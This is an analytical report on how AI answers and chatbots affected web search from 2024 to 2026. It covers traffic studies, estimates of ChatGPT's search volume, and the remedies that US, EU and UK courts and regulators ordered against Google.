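Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied Wikipedia's search traffic over a longer period. AI Overviews reached American users in May 2024 but did not become standard in Germany and France until 2025 at the earliest, so they compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and made a similar comparison with French. Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 to 3,559. Visits to the German versions, without AI Overviews, fell 10.8%. English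 articles therefore lost 5.45% relative to German ones, and 4.82% relative to French ones. The researchers estimated the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12–14%. This is an upper limit, because Google brought AI Overviews to other English-speaking countries before the end of 2024. English readers may also have taken up ChatGPT faster than German or French readers, and this method cannot separate that effect from the effect of AI Overviews. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals. Some websites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments on Reddit, a frequent source for AI Overviews, after the answers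 appeared.

### Google's reply that people search more

Google had dismissed earlier traffic studies for using the wrong time frames and unrepresentative queries, according to PPC Land. Those objections don't apply to Agarwal and Sen's study, which compared people over the same weeks on their own searches. Google also said the remaining clicks were of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a website or how often they left immediately.

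Google's main argument is that AI answers lead people to search more. It made its most specific claim in May 2025, when it said that AI Overviews had raised use of Google in the United States and India by over 10% for the kinds of query that show them. In October 2025 it said that AI Overviews drove "meaningful query growth", especially among younger people, and that AI Mode was already adding queries. It reported a record number of queries in April 2026, and in July Pichai repeated that both features increased the total.

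A 10% increase in these searches would not make up for the lost clicks. At 0.38 clicks per search instead of 0.61, websites would still get 31% fewer clicks from these searches. People would have to make about 60% more of them for websites to get as many visits as before.

Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searches, but this doesn't prove Google wrong. Google says the increase grows as people learn what they can ask. Americans had 20 months to learn before January 2026, and hiding the AI answers for two weeks may not have undone the habits they formed. Google could settle the question by publishing its own tests, in which it can withhold a feature from some users for much longer.

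Pichai also said in July 2026 that AI features sent "billions of clicks" to websites every week. Websites could still have lost many clicks overall. At 5 trillion searches a year and the click rates in the experiment, Google sends websites about 50 billion clicks a week, and 8% of that is 4 billion.

The extra queries matter more to Google's profit than the lost clicks, which cost it nothing directly. In the worked example, 1% more queries at 2 cents each would bring the leader $0.6 billion a year, as much as the AI answers cost after the 90% cut. The extra queries might earn less than average, but Google needs only a small increase to profit.

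The evidence on AI Mode is less favourable to Google. Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode results as exploratory because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. In August 2026 Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 1,100 people. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research*. Removing both AI features raised the rate at which people clicked through to websites by 8.8 percentage points, while giving them only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. People restricted to AI Mode trusted Google's information less, were less satisfied and complained that they couldn't easily reach particular websites. Their use of Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo rose by 11.2 points. Outside the experiment people choose when to use AI Mode, so the result doesn't mean Google is losing these users, but it gives Google a reason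 to keep the page of links.

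## 2024 to 2026: ChatGPT enters search and Bing becomes a supplier

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT while Google was adding AI answers to its search engine. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to everyone with an account on December 16, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025.

ChatGPT search relies on grounding, as Bing Chat did. ChatGPT chooses whether to search the web based on the question, and users can also click an icon to make it search. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), outside companies directly supply data on weather, share prices, sports scores, news and maps.

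Microsoft had tried to attract people to Bing by giving it a chatbot. OpenAI added search to a chatbot people already used, so nobody had to change a default. In April 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that most of its users came through its own website and apps, but he still worried about Google's hold on phones and browsers. *OpenAI would buy divested Chrome browser, executive says in US DOJ-Google trial* (Vasant, 2025) reports Turley's testimony that OpenAI couldn't afford the terms for a deal with Samsung. By November 2026, without such a deal, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

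### Where ChatGPT gets its web results

Microsoft announced in May 2023 that Bing would supply web results to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that when ChatGPT Search came out, OpenAI said only that it used "third-party search providers", but gave Bing as an example on a help page. Fortune (2024) also listed Bing as one of several engines behind the feature.

OpenAI had already tried to get Google's results too. In July 2024, while testing a prototype called SearchGPT, it asked for access to Google's search API, which would let its software send queries to Google's. Google already provided search results for Meta's AI assistant, and OpenAI wanted a similar arrangement. Google refused on August 13. Two days later Michelle Fradin, an OpenAI executive, wrote to ask why, and her email quoted Google as saying that a partnership would involve "too many complexities". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI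 would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the reason as too many competitors. Vasant's version, "complexities", is probably right because it quotes the email at length.

Turley described the request on April 22, 2025, at Judge Mehta's hearing on remedies for Google's monopoly. He said Google never answered in writing. He thought Meta had got better treatment because it was a much larger company, but he also knew Google had little reason to offer good terms to a competitor.

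OpenAI approached Google because it was unhappy with its existing supplier. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* quotes Turley on the "huge quality difference" between that supplier and Google. He did not name the supplier in court, but *OpenAI says it would be happy to scoop up Google’s Chrome* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) identifies it as Bing. Turley had a reason to stress the difference, because he was a witness for the government, which wanted Google to share search results and data with rivals, including OpenAI.

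His complaint is still plausible, even though Allcott and colleagues found that few people left Bing when its links got worse. A person can skip a bad link, but a language model has to write its answer from the pages it receives. People also ask ChatGPT long, unusual questions, and small search engines do worst on rare queries.

OpenAI was also building its own index, but PYMNTS's *Antitrust Trial Reveals Google Rejected OpenAI Partnership* reports that the company was years away from using it to answer most queries. Turley said it would be clear in five years whether OpenAI could do so. He worried that websites would block OpenAI's crawlers because ChatGPT sent them so few visitors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025). Google doesn't have that problem because websites depend on its traffic.

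In November 2026, ChatGPT's search probably still relied largely on Bing, together with OpenAI's own index, according to a report by The Verge summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that some people suspected OpenAI of sending certain queries to Google.

### Microsoft as investor, supplier and rival

By April 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. It also sold OpenAI web results and computing power, and its own chatbot competed with ChatGPT. In its July 2024 annual report, published days after OpenAI announced SearchGPT, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in both AI and search advertising.

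Microsoft could still gain when people moved from search engines to ChatGPT, because most of them came from Google. The worked example of the margin asymmetry argument assumed that Google had 30 queries for each of Bing's and that each query earned 2 cents. Suppose ChatGPT takes 31 queries in that proportion. Microsoft loses 2 cents on the one Bing query but can sell web results for all 31. Ignoring the cost of running those searches, any fee above 0.065 cents per query, or 65 cents per 1,000, covers its loss. On American desktops, where Google has only about eight queries for each of Bing's, the break-even fee is about 0.22 cents per query. The price OpenAI pays is not public.

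Supplying OpenAI was a safer way to profit from Google's losses than the one Nadella described in 2023, because Microsoft did not have to persuade anyone to use Bing. But it made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. Turley testified that OpenAI was free to work with other search providers, and OpenAI intended to replace much of what it bought with its own index.

Microsoft had supplied search results to other companies for years. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo had their own contracts, and smaller developers paid by the query through a public API. In February 2023, soon after launching the new Bing, Microsoft announced price increases for the API. In May, the main web search plan rose from $7 to $25 per 1,000 queries. Microsoft said the new prices reflected its investment in Bing.

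At $25 per 1,000 queries, a developer paid 2.5 cents per query. That was not far below the 3.2 cents Google earned per query in 2022, assuming it handled 5 trillion queries that year. A new search engine that bought results at this price and relied on advertising would have had little left to pay for a language model.

Microsoft closed the public API on August 11, 2025. It directed developers to Grounding with Bing Search, which initially cost $35 per 1,000 queries and worked only with AI agents built on Microsoft's cloud platform. The old API had returned a list of results that developers could rerank, store or feed to any language model. The new service gives them an answer that a model has written from Bing's results, with links.

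The price increase and the closure of the API fit Salop and Scheffman's idea of raising rivals' costs better than the attack on Google did. Developers who wanted to build a competitor to Bing Chat needed an index, and few companies other than Google and Microsoft had a large one to sell. Raising the price made rival chatbots more expensive to run, and closing the API pushed their developers towards Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft may simply have raised the price because a query that feeds a chatbot can be worth more to a developer than one that fills a page of links.

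In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership as part of OpenAI's reorganisation. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI continued to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft could therefore keep building Copilot with OpenAI's technology while earning money from ChatGPT, Copilot's largest competitor.

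### Whether ChatGPT users search less

Google and OpenAI could measure how many searches ChatGPT replaces, but neither has published an answer. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which uses the research firm Comscore's records of American households' desktop browsing. The records run from October 2024 to July 2025 and cover all three stages of the launch of ChatGPT Search. The paper measures changes in search habits among the 45,386 households that were active in every month.

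They made two comparisons, which gave different answers. The first covered 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, meaning in at least three consecutive weeks. The researchers measured the change in each household's weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo since the week before it started. They then subtracted the change over the same weeks among households that had not yet started but later did. The households made about 35 searches a week before they started.

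| Time since starting ChatGPT | All 1,008 households | 366 that started before February 5, 2025 | 642 that started later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | +8.8 searches a week | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| Weeks 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| Weeks 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | No separate estimate |

Searches first rose and then fell, and by weeks 20 to 30 they were down by about 39%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 65%. That estimate seems to rest almost entirely on the 366 households that started early, because the records end too soon to follow the others that far.

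Households that started using ChatGPT after ChatGPT Search became available to everyone cut back on ordinary search sooner than earlier adopters, which suggests that web search made ChatGPT a better substitute for Google. However, a statistical check showed that the two groups' use of ordinary search was already diverging before they adopted ChatGPT, so some of the difference may have another cause.

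The larger problem is that households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who begins looking for a job may use both ChatGPT and Google heavily for a few weeks and then need neither, and the fall in searches would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The comparison with households that haven't yet started can also mislead, because if they search more just before starting, those already using ChatGPT will seem to search less.

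The second comparison avoids this by using a date that OpenAI chose. On February 5, 2025, people who used ChatGPT without an account gained web search. Shi and colleagues compared 945 such households with 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not ChatGPT, from 18 weeks before the change to 25 weeks after it. The ChatGPT households had an extra 0.12 ChatGPT sessions a week afterwards. Their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo did not change detectably. The estimated change was zero, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way, which is narrow enough to exclude a fall of 13.8.

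### Why the two comparisons disagree

The comparisons measure different things. Households in the first went from little or no use of ChatGPT to regular use, and they could replace Google searches with anything the chatbot did, including arithmetic, translation and help with code. Households in the second already had all that and gained only web search. If ChatGPT replaces searches mainly by answering from its training, starting to use it would reduce Google searches a lot, and adding web search would reduce them only a little.

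They also cover different people. The first group had just become regular users, while many in the second had never created an account and may have used ChatGPT only occasionally. Using the feature about one more time every eight weeks could hardly cut their total searches by a third.

The comparison with Gemini users may also hide some of the effect. Google could already ground Gemini's answers in its own search results. If Gemini was replacing some of these households' ordinary searches in the same months, an equal fall in searches among ChatGPT users would have shown up as no difference between the groups.

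Shi and colleagues did find that the half of households that had searched least before February made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a 36% fall. Their estimate for heavier searchers was a rise, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that light searchers more often want something an answer can supply. Before the change, light searchers were more likely than heavier ones to click through to online tools and company websites, and less likely to go to social media, where they would have to visit the site itself.

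The fall in searches is hard to explain as direct replacement by ChatGPT. Light searchers had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches. Web search in ChatGPT could also have made their existing sessions more useful, but that would have to account for nearly all of the effect. The supporting evidence about websites is also weak, because the falls in visits to tools and company sites were within the margin of error under a different statistical method.

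The first comparison is stronger evidence of a decline in searches among regular ChatGPT users than of ChatGPT causing that decline. The second makes it unlikely that adding web search alone caused a large immediate drop. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Padilla and colleagues that also found a gradual decline in searches after households started using language models in 2022 and 2023, before ChatGPT Search existed. Another, by Gholami and colleagues, found a short-lived rise. Both patterns appear in the first comparison, at different times.

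None of this evidence covers phones. Google's total searches also kept growing despite ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying in October 2026 that queries were growing faster than at any time in the previous five years. Google's total can grow while ChatGPT users search less if AI Mode leads people to ask follow-up questions or if non-users search more.

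### How often ChatGPT sends people to websites

Shi and colleagues also counted referrals, which are visits to outside websites that began in ChatGPT or Google. At least one referral came from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referrals from it, compared with 10% for Google.

A session can contain many questions, so the gap per question must be wider. But many sessions involve no web search and give the user little to click on. Goodwin reports in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* that Semrush, a marketing software company, estimated that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. If sessions that used web search were about a third of the total and produced every referral, their referral rate would be at most 16%, still half of Google's.

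Counting visits instead of sessions makes ChatGPT appear to refer more traffic. The researchers recorded 168,111 referral visits and 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, or 0.41 visits per session, against 0.51 per Google query. A small number of ChatGPT sessions seem to produce many visits, perhaps because people doing research open one source after another. Referral rates were highest when people were also browsing sites for programmers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%).

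ChatGPT also sends a larger share of its referrals to academic, reference and technical websites than Google does. The share it sends to websites that depend on advertising is 27.5 percentage points smaller than Google's, so the publishers that most need visitors gain least from ChatGPT's growth. Google's referrals are more concentrated on a few very large sites such as Reddit and Amazon.

Google is one of the biggest destinations for people leaving ChatGPT, receiving 21.6% of all outbound clicks according to Semrush. Shi and colleagues excluded visits to search engines from their count. Many people evidently still finish a task on Google after starting it in ChatGPT.

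### One fifth of Google

Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at a dinner in New York on November 2, 2026, that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about one fifth of Google's volume. Fry did not give query counts for either company or say which period or countries the comparison covered.

It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as a search. Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that Fry defined a search as any question for which ChatGPT goes to the web, and gave people, places, finance and health as common subjects. Requests to define a word don't count if ChatGPT answers them without searching. But Ehsan quotes a broader definition from Fry, covering anything people would once have asked a search engine, which would include many of those requests.

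These estimates depend most on what counts as a search. *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume* (Stox, February 2026) compares the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in July 2025 with Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. To decide which messages were searches, Stox started with categories from an OpenAI and Harvard study of 1.5 million conversations.

| What counts as a search | Share of ChatGPT messages | Messages a day | Compared with Google |
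|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for facts, products or recipes | 24% | 0.6 billion | 4% |
| Any request for information or advice | 51.6% | 1.3 billion | 9% |
| Anything people used to look up on Google | 65% | 1.6 billion | 12% |
| Every message | 100% | 2.5 billion | 18% |

The same data thus give 4% to 18%, depending on what counts as a search. Stox prefers 12%, but the 65% behind it is his own judgement and includes translation and coding help, which people also ask Google for. The 18% figure, which counts even writing a poem as a search, is close to OpenAI's one fifth.

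Other companies' estimates fall in between. Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in chatbots, estimated 4–12% in October 2025. seoClarity, a marketing software company, estimated about 9% in early 2025 and later lowered this to 7.5%, although its daily number of ChatGPT searches had hardly changed. The later percentage uses seoClarity's estimate of 1.24 billion messages a day, based on the OpenAI research, and implies about 16.5 billion Google searches a day, more than Google's published figure. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports an estimate for October 2024 that put ChatGPT at about 5% of Google, counting every message as a search but leaving out the phone apps. All of these companies sell marketing services or software, and their customers are more likely to pay for help with ChatGPT if it looks large.

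These estimates mostly rest on data from 2025, and ChatGPT has grown a lot since. One fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion searches a day, or 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. That is plausible for one person, but harder to reconcile with Semrush's finding that only about a third of messages lead to a web search. At that rate, ChatGPT would need nearly 8 billion messages a day, three times as many as in July 2025, although its weekly users have grown by about 70% since then.

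OpenAI's claim could still be correct if people now write more messages or if ChatGPT searches the web more often than before. Semrush's data end in February 2026, after the share of sessions using web search had fallen for four straight months, according to MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*. But OpenAI decides how readily its models search, and a new model that searches more often would raise its count even if people asked no more questions. The count also leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from its training, such as one about a medicine, although typing the same question into Google counts as a search.

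Data from the Comscore households suggest a much lower number. They made 61.7 million Google queries and had 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, a ratio of about 150 to 1. Even with ten questions in each session, ChatGPT would have received fewer than 7% as many questions as Google. The data cover American desktop users up to July 2025 and probably undercount ChatGPT use. Comscore recorded ChatGPT use in at most 7.9% of active households in a month, while the research firm Datos, using another panel, found that 37% of American desktop users used it in September 2025.

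All of these recent estimates that count every use of search put ChatGPT near or above Bing, which handles about 1.2 billion queries a day, according to an estimate that Stox cites. ChatGPT earns far less from its searches than Google does. Fry said ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached a rate of more than $1 billion a year within 200 days. Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if ChatGPT has a fifth as many searches, Google earns roughly 50 times as much advertising revenue per search.

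### Copilot against ChatGPT and Gemini

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in November 2023 and added it to Windows and its office software. The chatbot had advantages that most challengers lack. For much of 2023, it offered GPT-4 for free, while OpenAI charged $20 a month for the same model in ChatGPT. Bing Chat could also search the web more than a year before ChatGPT Search came out.

ChatGPT nevertheless became many times larger than Copilot. In October 2025 Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users for all its Copilots combined, including the paid versions for office workers and programmers. That month OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. The gap in monthly users between Copilot and ChatGPT was even wider, because ChatGPT's weekly count leaves out people who used it that month but not that week.

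Microsoft's experience with Copilot resembles its experience with Bing. The company could show Copilot to nearly everyone with a Windows computer, but many of them used other products. Access to the best model did not help much either, because ChatGPT had it too and was already the best-known chatbot. People who were content with another product probably did not notice improvements to Copilot or Bing.

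Google has had more success in using its existing products to promote a chatbot. According to PPC Land's report on Datos panel data, Gemini's share of American desktop users rose from 10.4% in November 2025 to 16.1% in March 2026, as Google built it into Search, Android and its office software. ChatGPT's share fell from its peak of 37.1% to 34.8%. In the European Union and Britain, Gemini rose from 12.3% to 18.9% over the same months, and ChatGPT's share was 44.8% in March 2026. One person can use both chatbots, so Gemini's new users may not have left ChatGPT. Turley had told the court that Google could outspend OpenAI to put Gemini on phones, and Google was already paying Samsung to install it.

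## 2025 to 2026: What courts and regulators ordered

On September 2, 2025, a year after ruling that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, Judge Mehta ordered the company to supply search results to competitors. These may include OpenAI, whose request for search results Google had refused in August 2024. He did not require Google to sell any part of its business.

### What the Justice Department asked for

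The Justice Department and the states argued that ending the exclusive contracts would still leave Google with everything it had gained from them. They sought a long list of remedies lasting up to ten years, while Google offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years. Mehta set a six-year term and explained his choices in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

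| Request | Decision | Mehta's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser, and Android too if other remedies fail | Refused | Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints |
| Stop paying to be the default | Refused | Browser and phone makers would lose too much money |
| Show users a screen where they choose a search engine | Refused | Nobody had shown that such screens increase competition |
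| Let websites stay out of Google's index and AI training | Refused | It had nothing to do with the illegal contracts |
| Share index and user data with competitors | Granted in part | The contracts had helped Google collect the data |
| Supply search results and text ads to competitors | Granted, on ordinary commercial terms | Competitors need them while they build their own technology |

The refusal to ban payments mattered most to Apple, which received about $20 billion from Google in 2022. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that the company had to "pick what's best for our customers, and today, that is still Google". If Apple had kept Google without being paid, a ban would have saved Google about $20 billion a year without helping Bing. But a company that earns nothing from Google has more reason to accept an offer from Microsoft or OpenAI.

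Mehta wrote that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. MLex, a regulatory news service, objected that this could take many years, by which time the market may have changed.

### The limits on contracts

On December 5, the court's *Final Judgment* (2025) set precise rules to carry out Mehta's decision. Google may still pay Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, but each contract must end within a year. Google can't make its payment for one device depend on what Apple does with another, and Apple must be free to promote other search engines and chatbots. A phone maker can license Google's Play app store without installing Google Search or Chrome.

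The same rules cover Gemini. In January 2025, Google had agreed to pay Samsung to install the Gemini app and make it the phone's default assistant, under a contract running to the end of 2027. Samsung would get fixed monthly sums, a bonus for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The judgment rules out a contract that long for American phones.

Yearly contracts give competitors a regular chance to bid for the default, but they still have to match Google's price. OpenAI's Nick Turley had testified that his company couldn't afford a deal with Samsung.

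### How AI changed the judge's reasoning

Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case." No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did.

Mehta extended the remedy to AI chatbots over Google's objection that they were not part of the markets it had monopolised. He cited the antitrust case against Microsoft, whose illegal conduct had involved software such as the Netscape browser. In 2002 a court extended the remedy in that case to server software, because servers had become the newer threat to Windows. Mehta reasoned that chatbots grounded in web search do a similar job to search engines, and that Google couldn't use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for its AI products.

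AI also gave Judge Amit Mehta a reason to be cautious, because he found the AI business highly competitive and well funded. OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion, and it estimated that ChatGPT held about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to chatbots. Cue thought only AI companies could challenge Google to be Apple's default.

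MLex described this as "banking on AI displacing search". Mehta's findings were mixed. He found that no competitor had taken market share from Google, and he thought AI Overviews might have strengthened its position. Google's Liz Reid testified that US queries had risen 1.5–2% since AI Overviews were introduced. Google has publicly claimed a 10% rise in the kinds of query that show AI Overviews. If those were about 18% of searches, as Pew found in March 2025, total queries would have risen by about 1.8%, which is consistent with Reid's testimony.

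Mehta was therefore relying partly on a forecast. He wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte". OpenAI's claim in November 2026 that it had a fifth of Google's search volume supports his forecast, but the continued growth in Google's queries counts against it.

### What Google must share in the United States

Google must share data with any "Qualified Competitor", meaning a company that offers or plans to offer a search engine, search ads or a generative AI product in the United States, meets security standards, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to compete "in or with" the search market. Mehta added "or with" so that OpenAI and similar companies would qualify.

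The parties also disagreed about what counts as a generative AI product. The Justice Department's definition covered any product that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail. Google's covered little beyond its named apps. Under Mehta's definition, answering questions on a wide range of topics must be "among [a product's] principal functions". That covers ChatGPT and the Gemini app but not a photo editor.

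Google must hand over two kinds of data at marginal cost, meaning what it costs Google to provide the extra copy:

- For every page in its index, it must give the address, the dates when it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a mark for pages written for phones or computers, and a note of which pages are duplicates.
- It must give the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice during the six years. Google also uses RankEmbed in FastSearch, the quick search that grounds Gemini's answers.

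The index data lists web pages but doesn't include their contents. A competitor would know which pages are worth crawling but would still have to crawl them, and websites could still block it, as Turley feared they would block OpenAI. Google doesn't have to share its ranking algorithms or its advertising data.

Google must also sell competitors its search results under five-year licences. In the first year, a competitor can use these results for up to 40% of its American queries, and it can choose which ones. The limit then falls each year to push competitors towards independence. About 39% of Bing's searches are for rare terms, so if its American searches are similar, Microsoft could in theory use Google's results for all its rare American searches in the first year.

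The licence may not cover searches by chatbots, because it is limited to queries from "human end users" and excludes "synthetic queries", a term the judgment doesn't define. ChatGPT rewrites a user's question before searching, and may run several searches to answer it. If those searches count as synthetic, the licence would help DuckDuckGo more than OpenAI, although it seems designed for OpenAI.

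### Whether anyone has received data

Microsoft and OpenAI almost certainly meet the definition. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published with the judgment, Mehta named both, along with DuckDuckGo, as companies that would face no "red tape" when renewing their certification each year. Each still has to apply, agree to audits and convince the Justice Department and the states that it qualifies. A five-member Technical Committee advises them.

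There was no public report by early December 2026 of any company receiving data under the judgment, which took effect in February. The Justice Department and the states first have to settle the privacy safeguards for user data, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Google and the government were still arguing about the details in 2026. Google told Mehta that the government was trying to impose measures beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

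Both sides have also appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (July 2026). The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

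Google wants the D.C. Circuit to throw out the whole case. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", meaning that it won its position with a better product, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked the court to hear the appeal as early as December 9, 2026, Law360 reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ruling could therefore add a payment ban or end the data sharing before any competitor has had much use of it.

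### Europe's order

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms since March 2024, without the EU having to prove a monopoly. Google offered a dataset, but hardly anyone bought it.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google included a query in the data only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed between 90% and 100% of the different queries people had typed. The data was also four and a half months old on average and located users only by country. Google's filter left out rare searches, where Klein and colleagues had found that small search engines fall behind.

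On July 16, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, specified which search data Google must share with competitors. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the queries people type, the results they see and their order, and what they click. The company must share this data as quickly as Google itself receives it, as far as technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. Each competitor can have access for up to five years. The decision did not find a breach or impose a fine (European Commission, 2026).

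Chatbots that search the web can apply, despite Google's attempt to exclude them. An applicant needs 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and must either have run a search engine there for two years or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Bing easily meets these requirements. OpenAI is more than two years old, so it has to qualify through its time running a search engine. It launched ChatGPT Search at the end of October 2024, so it probably reached two years in autumn 2026.

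Competitors probably don't have the full dataset yet. Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset and has until January 2027 to set a price. The price must reflect the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, although very large search engines may have to pay more. The Commission rejected Google's proposal to charge according to what the data was worth.

A week after that order, the European Commission did find that Google had breached another rule, by ranking its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably in Google Search than those of other companies (*Commission Implementing Decision*, 2026).

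### Britain's conduct requirements

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the authority to set conduct requirements for the company. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 the authority proposed its first requirements for search. Google would have to rank websites fairly, show choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome, and let people transfer their search history to other services. It would also have to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews. None of these requirements would give competitors Google's click data.

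Britain proposed two remedies that Mehta had refused. The evidence on choice screens supports his refusal. When Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. A University of Antwerp analysis, which PPC Land reported, found that the EU's rules had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser but left Google with roughly 90% of search. Letting publishers opt out is meant to address a different harm, the visits that websites lose when Google answers the question itself.

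### Privacy and free-riding

Google's main public objection to the European order is privacy. According to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without proper anonymisation, and that this would endanger trade secrets and national security.

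Search records can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman because AOL had kept each person's searches together. The Commission's order requires Google to separate them, so that nobody can readily tell whether two queries came from the same person. Google must also remove exact times, account details, and queries that contain rare terms such as full names, passwords or street addresses.

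The Commission also replaced Google's test, which required 30 people to have typed the same words. Each user must instead belong to a group of at least 1,000 people who share the same location, device type and language. Unusual queries about common subjects can pass this test, which makes the data more useful, but some queries in the dataset therefore come from only one person. Contracts and yearly audits must address the remaining privacy risk, and they work only if companies comply.

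The order may be less useful to chatbots than it appears, because Google must also remove unusually long queries, the kind people type into chatbots.

Google also worries that competitors will rely on its work instead of doing their own. At a hearing in October 2025, it warned that a company might drop its plans to compete once certified and resell Google's results under its own name. Mehta agreed that this was a risk, so he required companies to renew their certification every year. The limit on search results also falls over time for this reason. In Europe, companies may not use the data to copy Google's results systematically or to train general-purpose AI models. The American licence is looser on AI because it lets a company use the data to serve people through a chatbot.

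The Commission has responded to the charge of free-riding by arguing that Google keeps its algorithms and so still has a reason to improve them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported data sharing as a way to lower the barriers that come from Google's size. Experiments are needed to measure how much data sharing lowers those barriers.

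### What happened when a small search engine lost the leader's data

The largest relevant experiment comes from China. In *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) worked with a technology company whose app had a small search engine. As users typed, the app suggested ways to complete their queries, chosen from its own suggestions and those of the country's leading search engine. In a 108-day experiment, the company randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to two groups. One group continued to get suggestions chosen from both sources, while the other got only the app's own.

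Without the leader's suggestions, people clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The researchers estimate that a 10% change in those clicks changes clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so clicks on the top result fell by only about 0.9%. The effect was larger for people who searched more.

Clicks on suggestions were down 8–9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last three or four. The drop was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more of its own data. The researchers think the app's own suggestions improved as it gathered this data, and that relying on the leader had slowed that process, though they call this evidence suggestive.

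This supports Mehta's decision to tighten the limit on competitors' use of Google's search results over time. A competitor benefits from the results immediately, and the tightening limit gives it a reason to keep improving its own. The finding applies less well to the user data. The Chinese company received finished suggestions, which replaced its own, whereas a competitor that receives Google's click records can use them to train its own ranking system while still collecting data from its users.

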